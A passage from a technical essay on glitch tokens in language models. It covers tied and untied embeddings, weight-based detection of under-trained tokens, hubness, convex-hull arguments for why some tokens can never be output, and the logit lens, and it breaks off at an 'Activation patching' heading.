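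The toy model shows how odd the result can be. Suppose the final state stays at (0.6, 0.8) and the pushes on " qzx" eventually add up to one whole h. Its vector is then

(0.1, 0.1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.5, −0.7),

and its logit is −0.86. But as an input, (−0.5, −0.7) points in almost the same direction as " the", which is at (−2, −2). Had the model been untied, " qzx" would still enter it pointing halfway between " cat" and " sat". Nothing in the training text connected " qzx" with " the", and the resemblance is a side effect of lowering a logit.

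Measurements on real models support the idea that the output side has more influence on tied vectors. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied OLMo model with the embeddings and unembeddings of an untied one of the same size, after aligning each pair of tables with the best-fitting linear map. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied unembeddings and 0.525 with the untied embeddings. The two models were trained on different versions of a dataset, but GPT-Neo and Pythia showed the same pattern. Scaling up the input part of the gradient during training reduced the bias toward the unembeddings, which is further evidence that the output part of the gradient causes it.

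Adam also shifts the average of the whole unembedding table. At each step, the gradients on all the unembeddings add up to zero, as they did in the toy model, where 0.48 equals 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.01, so under SGD the average never moves. Adam divides different tokens' gradients by different amounts, so the updates no longer add up to zero and the average drifts. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained GPT-2-style models with 760 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. With Adam, the average vector ended up 73 percent as long as a typical token's vector. With a version of Adam that uses one shared divisor for the whole vocabulary, it was 1 percent as long.

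This drift adds the same vector to every unembedding, which changes all logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is therefore harmless in an untied model without weight decay, but Kar points out that in a tied model it also shifts every input embedding.

This difference matters for the first glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins studied embeddings in GPT-2, whose input and output embeddings are tied, and replies from GPT-3, whose embeddings are not tied, according to someone who reportedly worked on it. If so, the peculiar vectors in GPT-2 come largely from its output side and may not exist in GPT-3. GPT-3's embedding for the same token would be close to its random starting value, and failures would come from layers that had never received such a vector. Both models would still have learned never to produce the token. They can therefore fail on the same string for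 partly different reasons, and findings about the position of GPT-2's embeddings, such as their distance from the average of all embeddings, may not apply to GPT-3.

GPT-J is a useful comparison because it has GPT-2's tokens but doesn't tie its input and output embeddings. The current Qwen3 models allow another comparison, since the versions with up to 4 billion parameters tie these embeddings and those with 8 billion or more do not.

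Even in GPT-2, the embedding and unembedding aren't perfectly symmetrical. The last layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number before the model computes the logits, so a token's effective unembedding is its embedding with each coordinate scaled by that number. The lengths of the two vectors are still closely correlated for most tokens, but not for some of the rarest.

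### Reading a token's history from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this theory into a way of finding under-trained tokens without seeing any training data. For untied models, they rank tokens by the length of their embeddings and treat the shortest as suspects. For tied models they use the shared direction of tokens that are never correct. They take a few tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and average their vectors to get a reference u. Each token's score is then its cosine distance from the reference:

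C_i = 1 − (w_i · u)/(‖w_i‖ ‖u‖).

A score near 0 means that the token's vector points the same way as those of the known unused tokens.

Byte values 245 to 255 are convenient reference tokens because many vocabularies include them even though UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses them. Anyone training a new model can also add dummy tokens that never occur in the training text. *MUTANT* (2025), which proposes a recipe for multilingual tokenizers, did this in tied models with a billion parameters and looked for the real tokens closest to the dummy tokens' average. It found far fewer suspects when the last tenth of the vocabulary consisted of multi-word tokens instead of the usual fragments.

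The best check on the method comes from OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied counts of each token's occurrences in the first pass through the training data. All the scores correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as absent ones, over about ten orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the vectors reflect training history, at least in a model with weight decay on its embeddings.

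Land and Bartolo used three repetitive prompts to confirm suspect tokens by their behaviour. One shows a device echoing its input about twenty times, one has an assistant restate a phrase before explaining what it means, and one repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the test records the highest probability the suspect token reaches at any point. The repetition makes the test lenient, so if a token stays below 1 percent throughout, the model has serious difficulty producing it.

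| Model | Embeddings | Confirmed / tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | tied | 3,161 / 5,117 | "ICTOGRAM" |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 800 / 5,117 | "EnglishChoose" |
| Command R | tied | 306 / 5,012 | "AddLanguageSpecificText" |
| Command R+ | tied | 75 / 5,012 | "tocguid" |
| Llama 2 7B | untied | 20 / 639 | "oreferrer" |
| Llama 2 70B | untied | 32 / 639 | "ederbörd" |
| Qwen1.5 32B | untied | 2,450 / 2,966 | "$PostalCodesNL" |

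Qwen's high count fits the earlier finding about borrowed tokenizers, because Alibaba built Qwen's vocabulary by adding some 50,000 tokens to the one OpenAI made for GPT-4. Differences between models in the same family are harder to interpret. Gemma 7B has a quarter as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 2B, although they share a vocabulary, and Command R+ has a quarter as many as Command R. A larger model may be better at copying a token it has hardly seen, or it may have had more training, but in Llama 2 the larger model has more confirmed tokens than the smaller one.

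The exact choice of score makes little difference. In GPT-2 Medium, all four versions that Land and Bartolo tried led to 49 confirmed tokens. In OLMo, five versions gave between 175 and 179. One of these versions first subtracts the average of the table to remove the common drift, but it was no better overall than simple cosine distance.

Sometimes the weights and the behaviour don't match, for good reasons. Many models have a marker that opens every text. It occurs constantly as an input, but the model never has to predict it, so its embedding is well trained while its unembedding looks like that of an absent token. In the test, the marker in AI21's Jamba model reached a probability of at most about one in 100 million. A model strongly biased towards English can also fail the test by translating a foreign token that it has learned well. Conversely, some tokens pass the test but still cause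 errors in ordinary prompts.

How informative an embedding's length is also depends on the weight decay applied to it. The first version of OLMo had no such decay, so the length was of no use and Land and Bartolo had to rely on the unembeddings. They note that developers often don't document their choice of weight decay.

### What counts of the training text add

OpenWebText provides a direct but approximate check of how often GPT-2 saw each token in training. Ninety-nine of the model's 50,257 tokens never occur in the dataset, including "assetsadobe", "EStreamFrame" and "?????-?????-". Most of the tokens that people had already identified as glitch tokens by their behaviour are also absent or rare.

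However, a token's count can overstate how much the model learns about it. The token "@#&" occurs 3,331 times in the archive, but 3,299 of those occurrences are in a script for a Minecraft add-on, one of the archive's 20,610 files. The other 32 are spread over 24 files and are mostly censored swear words. Thousands of repetitions in one script may all push the embedding in the same direction, and they show the model very little of how the token is used elsewhere. Similarly, a token made of 32 repetitions of the garbled characters "ÃÂ" occurs more than 9,000 times, but in only 26 files.

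Frequency also doesn't explain some cases. The token ".[" appears on lists of GPT-2's glitch tokens, yet it occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files. Many of these occurrences come before reference numbers copied from Wikipedia. One possible explanation is that such a token is almost no help in predicting the words that follow, so the layers learn to ignore it during training. A prompt about ".[" would then depend on information that the model normally discards. The evidence for this explanation is informal.

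### The short embeddings in gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which has nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-5. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) measured the length of every embedding. Most tokens formed one broad group, but about 936 formed a separate group with lengths of around 2. OpenAI gives the vocabulary size as 201,088 tokens, so the smaller group is roughly 0.5 percent of it.

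The short group consists of reserved tokens, the bytes from 245 to 255, two other single bytes and one anomalous byte sequence. Most of these can't appear in valid text, so they very likely never occurred in training. Finke attributes their short length to weight decay.

A reader objected that this assumes both that the decay acted separately from Adam's division and that the embeddings were untied. The first assumption matters because if the decay went through the division, it would be an unused embedding's only gradient, and Adam would scale it up to a full-sized step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a coordinate of 0.02 would then reach zero in about 70 steps, so a length of 2 would be hard to explain. Anyone with the weights can check whether the embeddings are tied, but the weights don't directly show how OpenAI applied decay.

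Another objection is that many developers exclude embeddings from decay. In that case, the 936 vectors could have started at a length of 2 and stayed there.

Finke suggests that the group's variance could be used to estimate how large the starting values were, and its mean to estimate how many steps the training took. But the two measurements don't provide separate information, because decay multiplies the average length and the spread around it by the same factor. Vectors that started small and never shrank therefore look the same as vectors that started large and shrank to that size. Telling them apart would require the starting scale or a copy of the model from early in training. The evidence that the tokens were absent from training is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of their length.

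More surprisingly, Finke found that many spam phrases in Chinese and obscure place names in Kannada and Thai have some of the longest embeddings, although they should have some of the shortest if rare tokens had short vectors. He asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss, four times each, to translate the 50 longest Chinese tokens and name their language. The models recognised some, including an advertising phrase for explicit videos, but missed many others. The number of correct answers for a phrase was moderately correlated with how often it appears on GitHub (rank correlation 0.448).

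Finke concludes that the unrecognised tokens were probably not in the training data, but their embeddings are long, and a token that never occurred should have a short one. They more likely occurred a few times. The Adam optimiser makes relatively large updates for rare tokens, and if a spam phrase always occurs in the same kind of text, these updates add up instead of cancelling. The embedding could become long while the model learned almost nothing about what the phrase means. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why a long embedding is poor evidence that the model knows a token, even though a short one is good evidence that the token is unused.

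### What training leaves undetermined

The theory so far predicts that the model will give an absent token a very low probability as an output. It predicts much less about what the model does when the token is an input. In an untied model, replacing an absent token's embedding with any other vector would leave the loss on the training text unchanged, so the training data can't favour one response to that token over another.

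A very small model shows what decides the matter instead. Let it predict

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and train it by gradient descent on the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)². The gradient for w₂ is (ŷ − y)x₂. Now suppose that all training inputs lie along the first axis, so x₂ is always 0. Then the gradient for w₂ is always 0 as well, and w₂ keeps its random starting value forever.

Suppose the correct rule is y = 3x₁. One training run starts with weights of (0.1, −0.7) and ends at (3, −0.7), and another starts with (0.1, 0.4) and ends at (3, 0.4). Both resulting models predict the training data perfectly. Given the new input (0, 1), the first outputs −0.7 and the second outputs 0.4, which are the starting values of their second weights and don't depend on the training data.

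Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, prove the general version. In a single-layer linear model, the input space divides into directions along which the weights are learned independently. Ignoring noise, the error in each direction shrinks as exp(−λt/τ), where t is training time, τ depends on the learning rate, and λ (here not the strength of weight decay) measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction. The weights never change along directions where λ is 0, and Advani and Saxe call these directions together the frozen subspace.

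An embedding table fits this description well. Looking up a token is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, so each token has its own axis and λ is proportional to how often the token occurs. Suppose one token occurs 10,000 times in the training text and another 10 times. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, when the common token's weight has moved 99.9 percent of the way to its ideal value, the rare token's weight will have moved 0.7 percent of the way. Adam narrows this gap for rare tokens, but no optimiser can extract information from a token that never occurs.

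The training method can still remove the random values. *Minnorm training* (2018) used three-layer linear networks with more hidden units than examples. The starting weights in the frozen subspace persisted under ordinary gradient descent and harmed predictions on new inputs. A method that also minimised the size of the weights removed these starting values. Weight decay would do the same to w₂ in the small example, and both runs would then answer 0 to the new input. That answer is predictable, but it comes from the decay rather than the data.

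An input that is always present can cause the same problem as one that is always absent. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) considers networks trained with one input bit held constant. The weights on that bit get the same gradient as the bias, the layer's constant term, so the difference between them stays at its initial value.

For example, suppose a model with one weight w and a bias b is trained only on the input 1, with 2 as the correct output. If b starts at 0.1 and w at −0.3, training moves b to 1.2 and w to 0.8, which add up to 2. For the input −1, the trained model's output is b − w = 0.4, the same as before training. Training changed the weight, but the response to the new input still depends only on the initial values.

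Deep networks differ because all tokens go through the same layers. Advani and Saxe note that directions are no longer learned independently once a linear network has several layers. In a language model, tokens also share directions for a simpler reason. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so the embeddings of common tokens almost certainly span all 768. Although an absent token has its own axis in the vocabulary, its embedding has no axis of its own in the residual stream. Whatever that embedding is, it is a combination of embeddings that the layers have processed many times.

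The model's layers are nonlinear, so their response to the absent token can be quite unlike their responses to the familiar tokens whose embeddings combine to form its own, and nothing in training tested whether that response was sensible. If the layers were linear, the response would be the same combination of their responses to the familiar tokens, and training would have determined it completely, given the embedding. Even with an unfamiliar input, the layers still apply the operations they learned from ordinary text, which is probably why GPT-3 answered with English words and insults rather than random characters.

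In an untied model, the randomness comes mainly from the token's embedding, which the trained layers turn into an output. Two models trained on identical text from different random starts could therefore link the same absent token to different concepts. The token's vector is more constrained in a tied model, because it must also give a low logit for the final states that occur in training. This roughly fixes the vector's component along the average final state, but does little to constrain the hundreds of other directions that the layers also use.

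## What the position of an embedding explains

The first glitch tokens attracted attention because they kept appearing near the centres of clusters, so Rumbelow and Watkins next examined their positions in embedding space as a whole. They averaged all 50,257 embeddings to get the centroid, then measured each token's straight-line distance from it. They expected the glitch tokens to be the nearest.

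In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 from the centroid, compared with an average of 1.003 for all tokens. The pattern is similar in GPT2-small. In GPT2-xl, however, the odd tokens are among the farthest from the centroid, and the nearest are some of the most common tokens in English text.

| Model | Average distance | Among the nearest | Among the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | " externalToEVA" (1.53), "quickShip" (1.53) | "SPONSORED" (5.57), "soDeliveryDate" (5.41) |
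| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | "'re" (1.10), " It" (1.11) | "rawdownload" (3.34), "embedreportprint" (3.33) |
| GPT-J | 1.003 | " attRot" (0.062), " SolidGoldMagikarp" (0.063) | "gif" (1.23), "kids" (1.20) |

Even GPT2-small fits the hypothesis only loosely. Its nearest tokens are at 45 percent of the average distance, compared with 6 percent in GPT-J. Another glitch token, "inventoryQuantity", is one of the farthest, at 5.23.

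Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, since GPT2-xl repeated about half of the anomalous tokens and the other two models only a fifth. The three models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't settle the question. A better test would check whether a single model fails more often to repeat tokens near the centroid than tokens far from it.

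The 20 farthest tokens in GPT2-xl are all between 3.32 and 3.34 from the centroid, and the 21 nearest in GPT2-small are all between 1.530 and 1.537. Both lists mix names such as " TheNitrome" with control characters, nearly all of which appear untrained in GPT-2, according to Land and Bartolo. The tokens in each list may be in the same place, though equal distances don't prove it. Training a tied model would put them there because it pushes all absent tokens in nearly the same direction. How far that place is from the centroid then depends on where the other 50,000 tokens end up. This would explain why Land and Bartolo's score, which is based on the angle to known unused tokens, works across tied models while distance from the centroid does not.

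### Why a central token is close to everything

*Mapping the semantic void* describes the shape of GPT-J's cloud of embeddings. A typical embedding has a length of about 2, and the centroid is 1.718 from the origin. Most tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, with about 1,000 closer and 500 farther away. Since 1.718² + 1.003² is about 1.99², by Pythagoras a typical embedding is the sum of a shared part of length 1.718 and an individual part of length about 1 at right angles to it.

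In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two ordinary GPT-J tokens are therefore about √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only about √(1² + 0.063²) = 1.002 from an ordinary token. Unless two ordinary tokens are closely related, each is nearer to " SolidGoldMagikarp" than to the other.

The same arithmetic explains how the tokens were first found. The centre of a cluster is an average of its members, so it lies closer to the centroid than they do. If the cluster's centre is a distance s from the centroid and its members are at distance 1, a typical member is √(1 − s²) from the cluster's centre, while a token at the centroid is only s away. For s = 0.5, the typical member is 0.87 away and the token at the centroid is 0.5 away, so the token nearest the cluster's centre is unrelated to the cluster. This happens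 whenever s is below about 0.71.

Mathematicians call this effect hubness. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) measure it in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* by counting how many points have a given point among their ten nearest neighbours. Every point's count would be ten if being a neighbour were always mutual. They call a point a hub if its count reaches 100. They compared unembeddings by straight-line distance in five models and found that most of the top hubs were junk, including line breaks followed by runs of spaces in Pythia, the placeholder "madeupword0000" in OPT and the fragment "supernat" in OLMo.

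Hubs can mislead anyone who interprets a token by its neighbours. Rumbelow and Watkins found many glitch tokens among those nearest to " newcom", the word that GPT-3 kept producing, but they got similar lists for almost any token they tried. A list of neighbours is informative only if it differs from the lists for randomly chosen tokens.

The model itself predicts the next token using dot products rather than straight-line distance, and Nielsen and colleagues found that the hubs under dot products are useful. They are common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often among the most likely continuations. When Pythia's top prediction was one of these hubs, it was right 39 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 28 percent for other predictions. Hubness therefore explains why glitch tokens appeared in the clusters, but not why a model fails to repeat them.

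### Why an interior token can never score highest

A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's results conjectured that glitch tokens' embeddings lie inside the convex hull of the other tokens' embeddings, and that this makes glitch tokens impossible to output. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them.

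The second half of the conjecture has a short proof if the points are unembeddings and each logit is the dot product of its token's unembedding with the final state h.

1. If a token's unembedding w₀ lies inside the hull of the others, it is a weighted average of them: w₀ = Σ aᵢwᵢ, where no weight aᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1.
2. Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives w₀ · h = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ · h). The token's logit is therefore the same weighted average of the other logits: z₀ = Σ aᵢzᵢ.
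3. A weighted average cannot be larger than the largest number that goes into it. So z₀ is at most the highest of the other logits.
4. The two can be equal only if every token with a positive weight has the same logit. At best, then, the token ties for first place.

The argument holds for every h, so no prompt and no change to the layers before the unembedding can make such a token the clear first choice.

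The token " qzx" in the toy model is a case of this. Its vector (0.1, 0.1) equals 0.35 × (2, 0) + 0.35 × (0, 2) + 0.30 × (−2, −2), so it lies inside the triangle formed by " cat", " sat" and " the". Applying the same weights to their logits gives

0.35 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 1.6 + 0.30 × (−2.8) = 0.14,

which is the logit that the model computed directly. For " qzx" to come first, the other three logits would have to average more than the highest of them.

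An interior token can still have a substantial probability. The proof implies only that some other token is at least as likely, so an interior token's probability can't exceed 50 percent. At temperature 0 the model never picks an interior token, barring a tie. At higher temperatures it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so " qzx", at 12 percent, would appear fairly often.

An unwanted token can also end up outside the hull. If training keeps subtracting the final state (0.6, 0.8) from the vector for " qzx", the token leaves the triangle once the total subtracted reaches about 2.1 times that state. At three times, its vector is (−1.7, −2.3), a corner of the new hull. The token then has the highest logit when h is (0, −1), but this doesn't matter if no text produces such a state. The distant tokens in GPT2-xl may be of this kind.

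### Stolen probability

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the theorem in *Stolen Probability*, before the conjecture about glitch tokens. The title refers to tokens on the hull taking probability from those inside. They then looked for the effect in two small language models of an older type, recurrent networks, with 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. The standard program for computing convex hulls was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate method that eliminates directions in which a word could score highest. If none are left, it classes the word as interior.

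In the simpler model with 50 dimensions, the method classed 6,155 words as interior. Demeter and colleagues recorded the highest probability that the model gave each word anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. The average was 0.004 percent for interior words and 44 percent for the rest. A model based only on counts of three-word sequences, which has no such geometric limit, gave the interior words an average of 21 percent, so the text did contain contexts in which they could be predicted well.

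The number of interior words is less meaningful, because Demeter and colleagues adjusted the method until it found at least 1,000 of them. The gap in probability is harder to dismiss, although it narrows as dimensions are added. In the second model with 200 dimensions, the interior words averaged 40 percent, more than the 31 percent from the word counts. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that model, because it averages several probability distributions, and a token can come first in the average without coming first in any of them.

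### Three million random directions

The reader who proposed the conjecture could not compute the hull of GPT-J's embeddings either, and tested the conjecture by random sampling instead. A token whose embedding lies inside the hull can never have the largest dot product with any vector, so the reader drew 3 million random vectors to stand in for h and recorded which token's embedding had the largest dot product with each one.

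Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 (1 percent) never came first. These included 85 of the 133 tokens (64 percent) that Rumbelow and Watkins had judged "truly weird", among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a control that repeated the draws with an equal number of random vectors in place of the embeddings, every vector came first at least 16 times, so chance does not explain why 510 tokens never did.

But most of the tokens that scored zero aren't weird. Only one in six is on the list of 133. Another 72 come from the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are the letters, digits and punctuation marks of an ordinary keyboard. GPT-J can output these. It copied all 100 nonsense strings of letters and numbers in Rumbelow and Watkins's test, which would be very hard to do without single characters. So a score of zero in this experiment can't mean that the model is unable to produce the token.

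A token that comes first in even one random draw cannot be interior to the hull, so the conjecture fails for the 48 weird tokens that did, at least for the vectors in this experiment. A token that never comes first may be interior, or it may be a corner that almost never comes first in random draws.

A token near the centroid could be a corner of the hull and still never get the highest score in random draws. Subtracting the centroid's own dot product from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and each token's score then varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation equal to its distance from the centroid. Most GPT-J tokens have a distance of about 1, and the highest of 50,000 such scores is usually a little over 4. The standard deviation for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063, so it would need a draw about 65 standard deviations above its average to reach that score. That won't happen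 in 3 million draws, or even in 3 trillion.

The same calculation suggests that any token within about 0.8 of the centroid would probably score zero. So the experiment largely re-identified the tokens close to the centroid. The control doesn't address this problem, because random vectors all lie at about the same distance from their centroid, so none is at a disadvantage.

### Which vectors the experiment used

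The proof concerns unembeddings, which GPT-J stores separately from its input embeddings. The experiment almost certainly used the input embeddings. Two of its ten most frequent winners, "gif" and "kids", are also among the farthest tokens in Rumbelow and Watkins's list for GPT-J. The average distance they give, 1.003, matches the one in *Mapping the semantic void*, where the experiments place new vectors in the table and then prompt the model with them. That works only with the input embeddings. The position of " SolidGoldMagikarp" among them therefore doesn't show whether GPT-J can output it.

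Weight decay should have shrunk the embeddings of tokens absent from GPT-J's training text towards zero, yet they cluster at a distance of 1.7 from the origin. An input layer that adds the same learned vector to every token's embedding would explain this. Ordinary text would train the shared vector while decay shrank the absent token's own vector, leaving their sum close to the centroid. This is a guess, but GPT-J's training code would show whether the model has such a layer.

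A second obstacle is that GPT-J's output layer adds a bias, a fixed number for each token, to the logits. A bias can give an interior token the highest logit. If the toy model added 2 to the logit of " qzx", it would rise to 2.14, above the 1.6 of " sat". Biases can therefore matter, although Demeter and colleagues argued that they do not, partly because those in one of their models were small on average. They may be right about that model. With biases, a token can never have the single highest logit if its unembedding is a weighted average of the others and its bias is no larger than the same weighted average of their biases.

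Neither complication applies to GPT-2, which uses one table for input and output and has no output bias. Its last layer normalisation adds a learned vector, but that vector is part of h, so the proof already covers it.

### An exact test

It isn't necessary to compute the whole hull to find out whether one token can come first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) give an exact test for a single token in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Token t scores highest if some state h satisfies

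(wᵢ − wₜ) · h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0 for every other token i,

where bᵢ is the bias of token i. Each of these conditions restricts h to one side of a flat boundary. The question is whether any region lies on the correct side of all the boundaries at once. Linear programming, a standard technique for problems in which every condition has this form, can answer it.

Grivas and colleagues ask the program for the largest ball that fits in the region. It looks for the h and the radius r that make r as large as possible while

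(wᵢ − wₜ) · h + r‖wᵢ − wₜ‖ ≤ bₜ − bᵢ

for every other token, with each coordinate of h between −100 and 100. If a ball fits, its centre is a state in which token t comes first. If the conditions have no solution, no state in that range works. For GPT-J, this means about 50,000 conditions on 4,096 unknowns for each token.

Running the linear program for every token in a vocabulary is too slow, so a quicker search runs first. It first sets h equal to the token's own unembedding, which often works because a vector tends to have a large dot product with itself. If another token scores higher, the search reflects h across the boundary where the two tokens tie and checks again, for up to 2,500 steps. Success proves that the token can come first, and the linear program is then run only on the tokens for which the search failed.

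Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT2-small, and found no token that could never be the model's top prediction. The convex-hull explanation therefore fails for every token in GPT2-small, including those near the centroid. Yet this model failed to repeat 79 percent of the anomalous tokens in Rumbelow and Watkins's test.

Thirteen of the translation models had such tokens, with as many as 184 in one Arabic-to-English model. All thirteen came from a single family with 512 dimensions and an output bias. The tokens were mostly single characters or garbled strings, and the rarest tokens were generally the most likely to be affected or the hardest to clear. Chance also plays a part. In a group of Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random starting weights, the quick search left 8 tokens unresolved in one model, 3 in another and 366 in a third, although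 the exact test cleared all of them.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more transformer language models and again finding no such tokens. Nobody seems to have published a result for GPT-J, but the method would work on it. An investigator would load the unembeddings and biases, run the quick search on the 133 weird tokens, and use the linear program for any that remained.

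This analysis might be possible even on a closed model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that a model's possible sets of logits all lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Someone who collects enough outputs can reconstruct that space and then check whether any set of logits in it ranks a given token first.

### Why interior tokens are uncommon

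With 768 dimensions, each of 50,257 tokens can have a state in which it comes first. Even two dimensions would be enough if all the unembeddings were different points on a circle, because every one of them would be a corner, however many there were. Giving every token a state in which it comes first is a much weaker requirement than producing every order, which too few dimensions do prevent. With four tokens in two dimensions, as in the toy model, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur.

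*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that limited dimensions need not restrict which token a model ranks first. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even random unembeddings can give accurate probabilities for the few most likely tokens. In simulations by Grivas and colleagues, a random table with 10,000 tokens had no interior tokens above about 30 dimensions. When a large model does have an interior token, the cause is how its vectors are arranged, rather than a lack of dimensions.

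A suitable h may exist without the model ever reaching it, because GPT-2's last layer normalisation rules out many values of h. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional unembeddings 2 and −1. The second token ranks first only when h is negative. But if the normalised part varies only between −1 and 1 and the learned vector added to it is 3, then h always lies between 2 and 4, so the second token never ranks first. An absent token in GPT-2 could be shut out in this way without being interior, since training pushes its vector away from whatever the final states have in common. Adding the normalisation's limits to the conditions on h would test this.

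The layers may never produce the final state needed to output a token, even if the normalisation allows that state. Grivas and colleagues suspect that some tokens are very hard to output because training has difficulty steering the final state into a region that their own search struggles to find. In such cases the geometry of the unembeddings permits the token, and the layers cause the failure.

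### What the position of the input adds

The convex-hull argument can explain why a model never outputs a token, but not how the model behaves when that token is in its input. A token that can never be the most likely output may still work normally as an input, as the start-of-text marker does. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" were an interior token in some model, this would explain why the model didn't repeat it, but not why it replied with "distribute".

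Where a token's embedding lies can affect whether the model can tell that token from others. In GPT-J, " attRot" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" are both about 0.06 from the centroid. If their offsets from the centroid point in unrelated directions, the two tokens are only about 0.09 apart, a sixteenth of the usual distance between tokens. The first layer therefore receives nearly the same vector for a variable name from a space-flight game and for the name of a Reddit user. This distance alone doesn't determine whether the model confuses them, because the layers may amplify a small difference or make no use of it.

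## Following a trigger through the layers

In GPT-J, the embeddings of " attRot" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" are almost identical. The model first applies layer normalisation to each embedding, which can keep two such tokens nearly identical or turn them into very different inputs, depending on the length of the centroid vector.

Three coordinates are enough to show why. Suppose the centroid is (c, 0, 0), one rare token is at (c, 0.06, 0) and another is at (c, 0, 0.06). The two are 0.085 apart whatever c is. Dividing each vector by its length, as the toy model does, gives:

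| Centroid length c | One token | The other token | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | (0.999, 0.035, 0) | (0.999, 0, 0.035) | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | (0.16, 0.99, 0) | (0.16, 0, 0.99) | 1.40 |

GPT-J matches the top row, since its centroid has length 1.718 and both tokens are about 0.06 from it. Two ordinary GPT-J tokens are about 0.71 apart after the same rescaling. The bottom row is more like an untied model in which weight decay has shrunk the embeddings of absent tokens almost to zero.

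Real layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates. This removes any part of the centroid that is the same in every coordinate, so c should be the centroid's length after this subtraction. In GPT-2, two tokens at the same position share a position vector, which has the same effect as a longer centroid.

Either way, the model's different replies to the two tokens start from a difference of less than 0.1. In the top row, a later step has to amplify that difference. A single neuron with a weight of 30 on the second coordinate could do this, because it would receive about 1 from one token and 0 from the other. In the bottom row, normalisation amplifies the difference, and the layers respond to directions unrelated to the string. An investigator has to look inside the model to find out which later steps matter.

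### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). As *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) sets out in equations, the model's real logits are

W · LN(h + everything that later layers add),

where h is the residual stream at some layer and W is the table of unembeddings. The logit lens leaves out the later layers and computes

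W · LN(h).

In the toy model, the text ending in " cat" gives these readings:

| Point in the model | Residual stream | Logit of " cat" | Logit of " sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| After attention | (2, 1) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| After feed-forward layer | (3, 4) | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The attention layer narrows the gap and the feed-forward layer reverses it. If the text ends in " qzx" instead, the reading at the embedding is 1.4 for both " cat" and " sat" but only 0.14 for " qzx", even though the embedding is that of " qzx" itself. An interior token can never rank first in the logit lens, for the same reason it can never be the model's top prediction.

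When nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the middle layers often held a rough version of the final prediction. For the text "GPT-3, an aut", the prediction was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". The input token disappeared from the top of the list after the first layer.

To study how GPT-2 copies a word, nostalgebraist used a text containing the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word appeared in the lens only in the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word's own rank stayed remarkably high throughout the layers. Early layers may preserve surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but in another text the tokens "G" and "PT" were not preserved this way when they first appeared.

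Repeating a glitch token would require the same kind of copying. An investigator could track the rank of " SolidGoldMagikarp" at its own position in GPT-2 and compare it with the rank of "plasma". If the glitch token's rank fell sharply after the first layer, the model might not be storing the token in a form that it can copy later. But the token might also be stored in a form the lens doesn't detect. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its internal vectors at every layer and still do the same computation, but the lens would then return nonsense.

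In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the logit lens useful but often brittle. They train a separate translation into vocabulary scores for each layer. Anthropic's more recent J-lens adds a matrix, and is equivalent to the logit lens if that matrix leaves the state unchanged. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026) reports that the logit lens did better on GPT-2. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the J-lens is likely to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives.

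Even a clear reading doesn't establish a cause, because a middle layer may contain information that the later layers never use. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which uses the logit lens to check whether models internally favour English tokens, describes its readings as "suggestive rather than causal evidence".

### Activation patching

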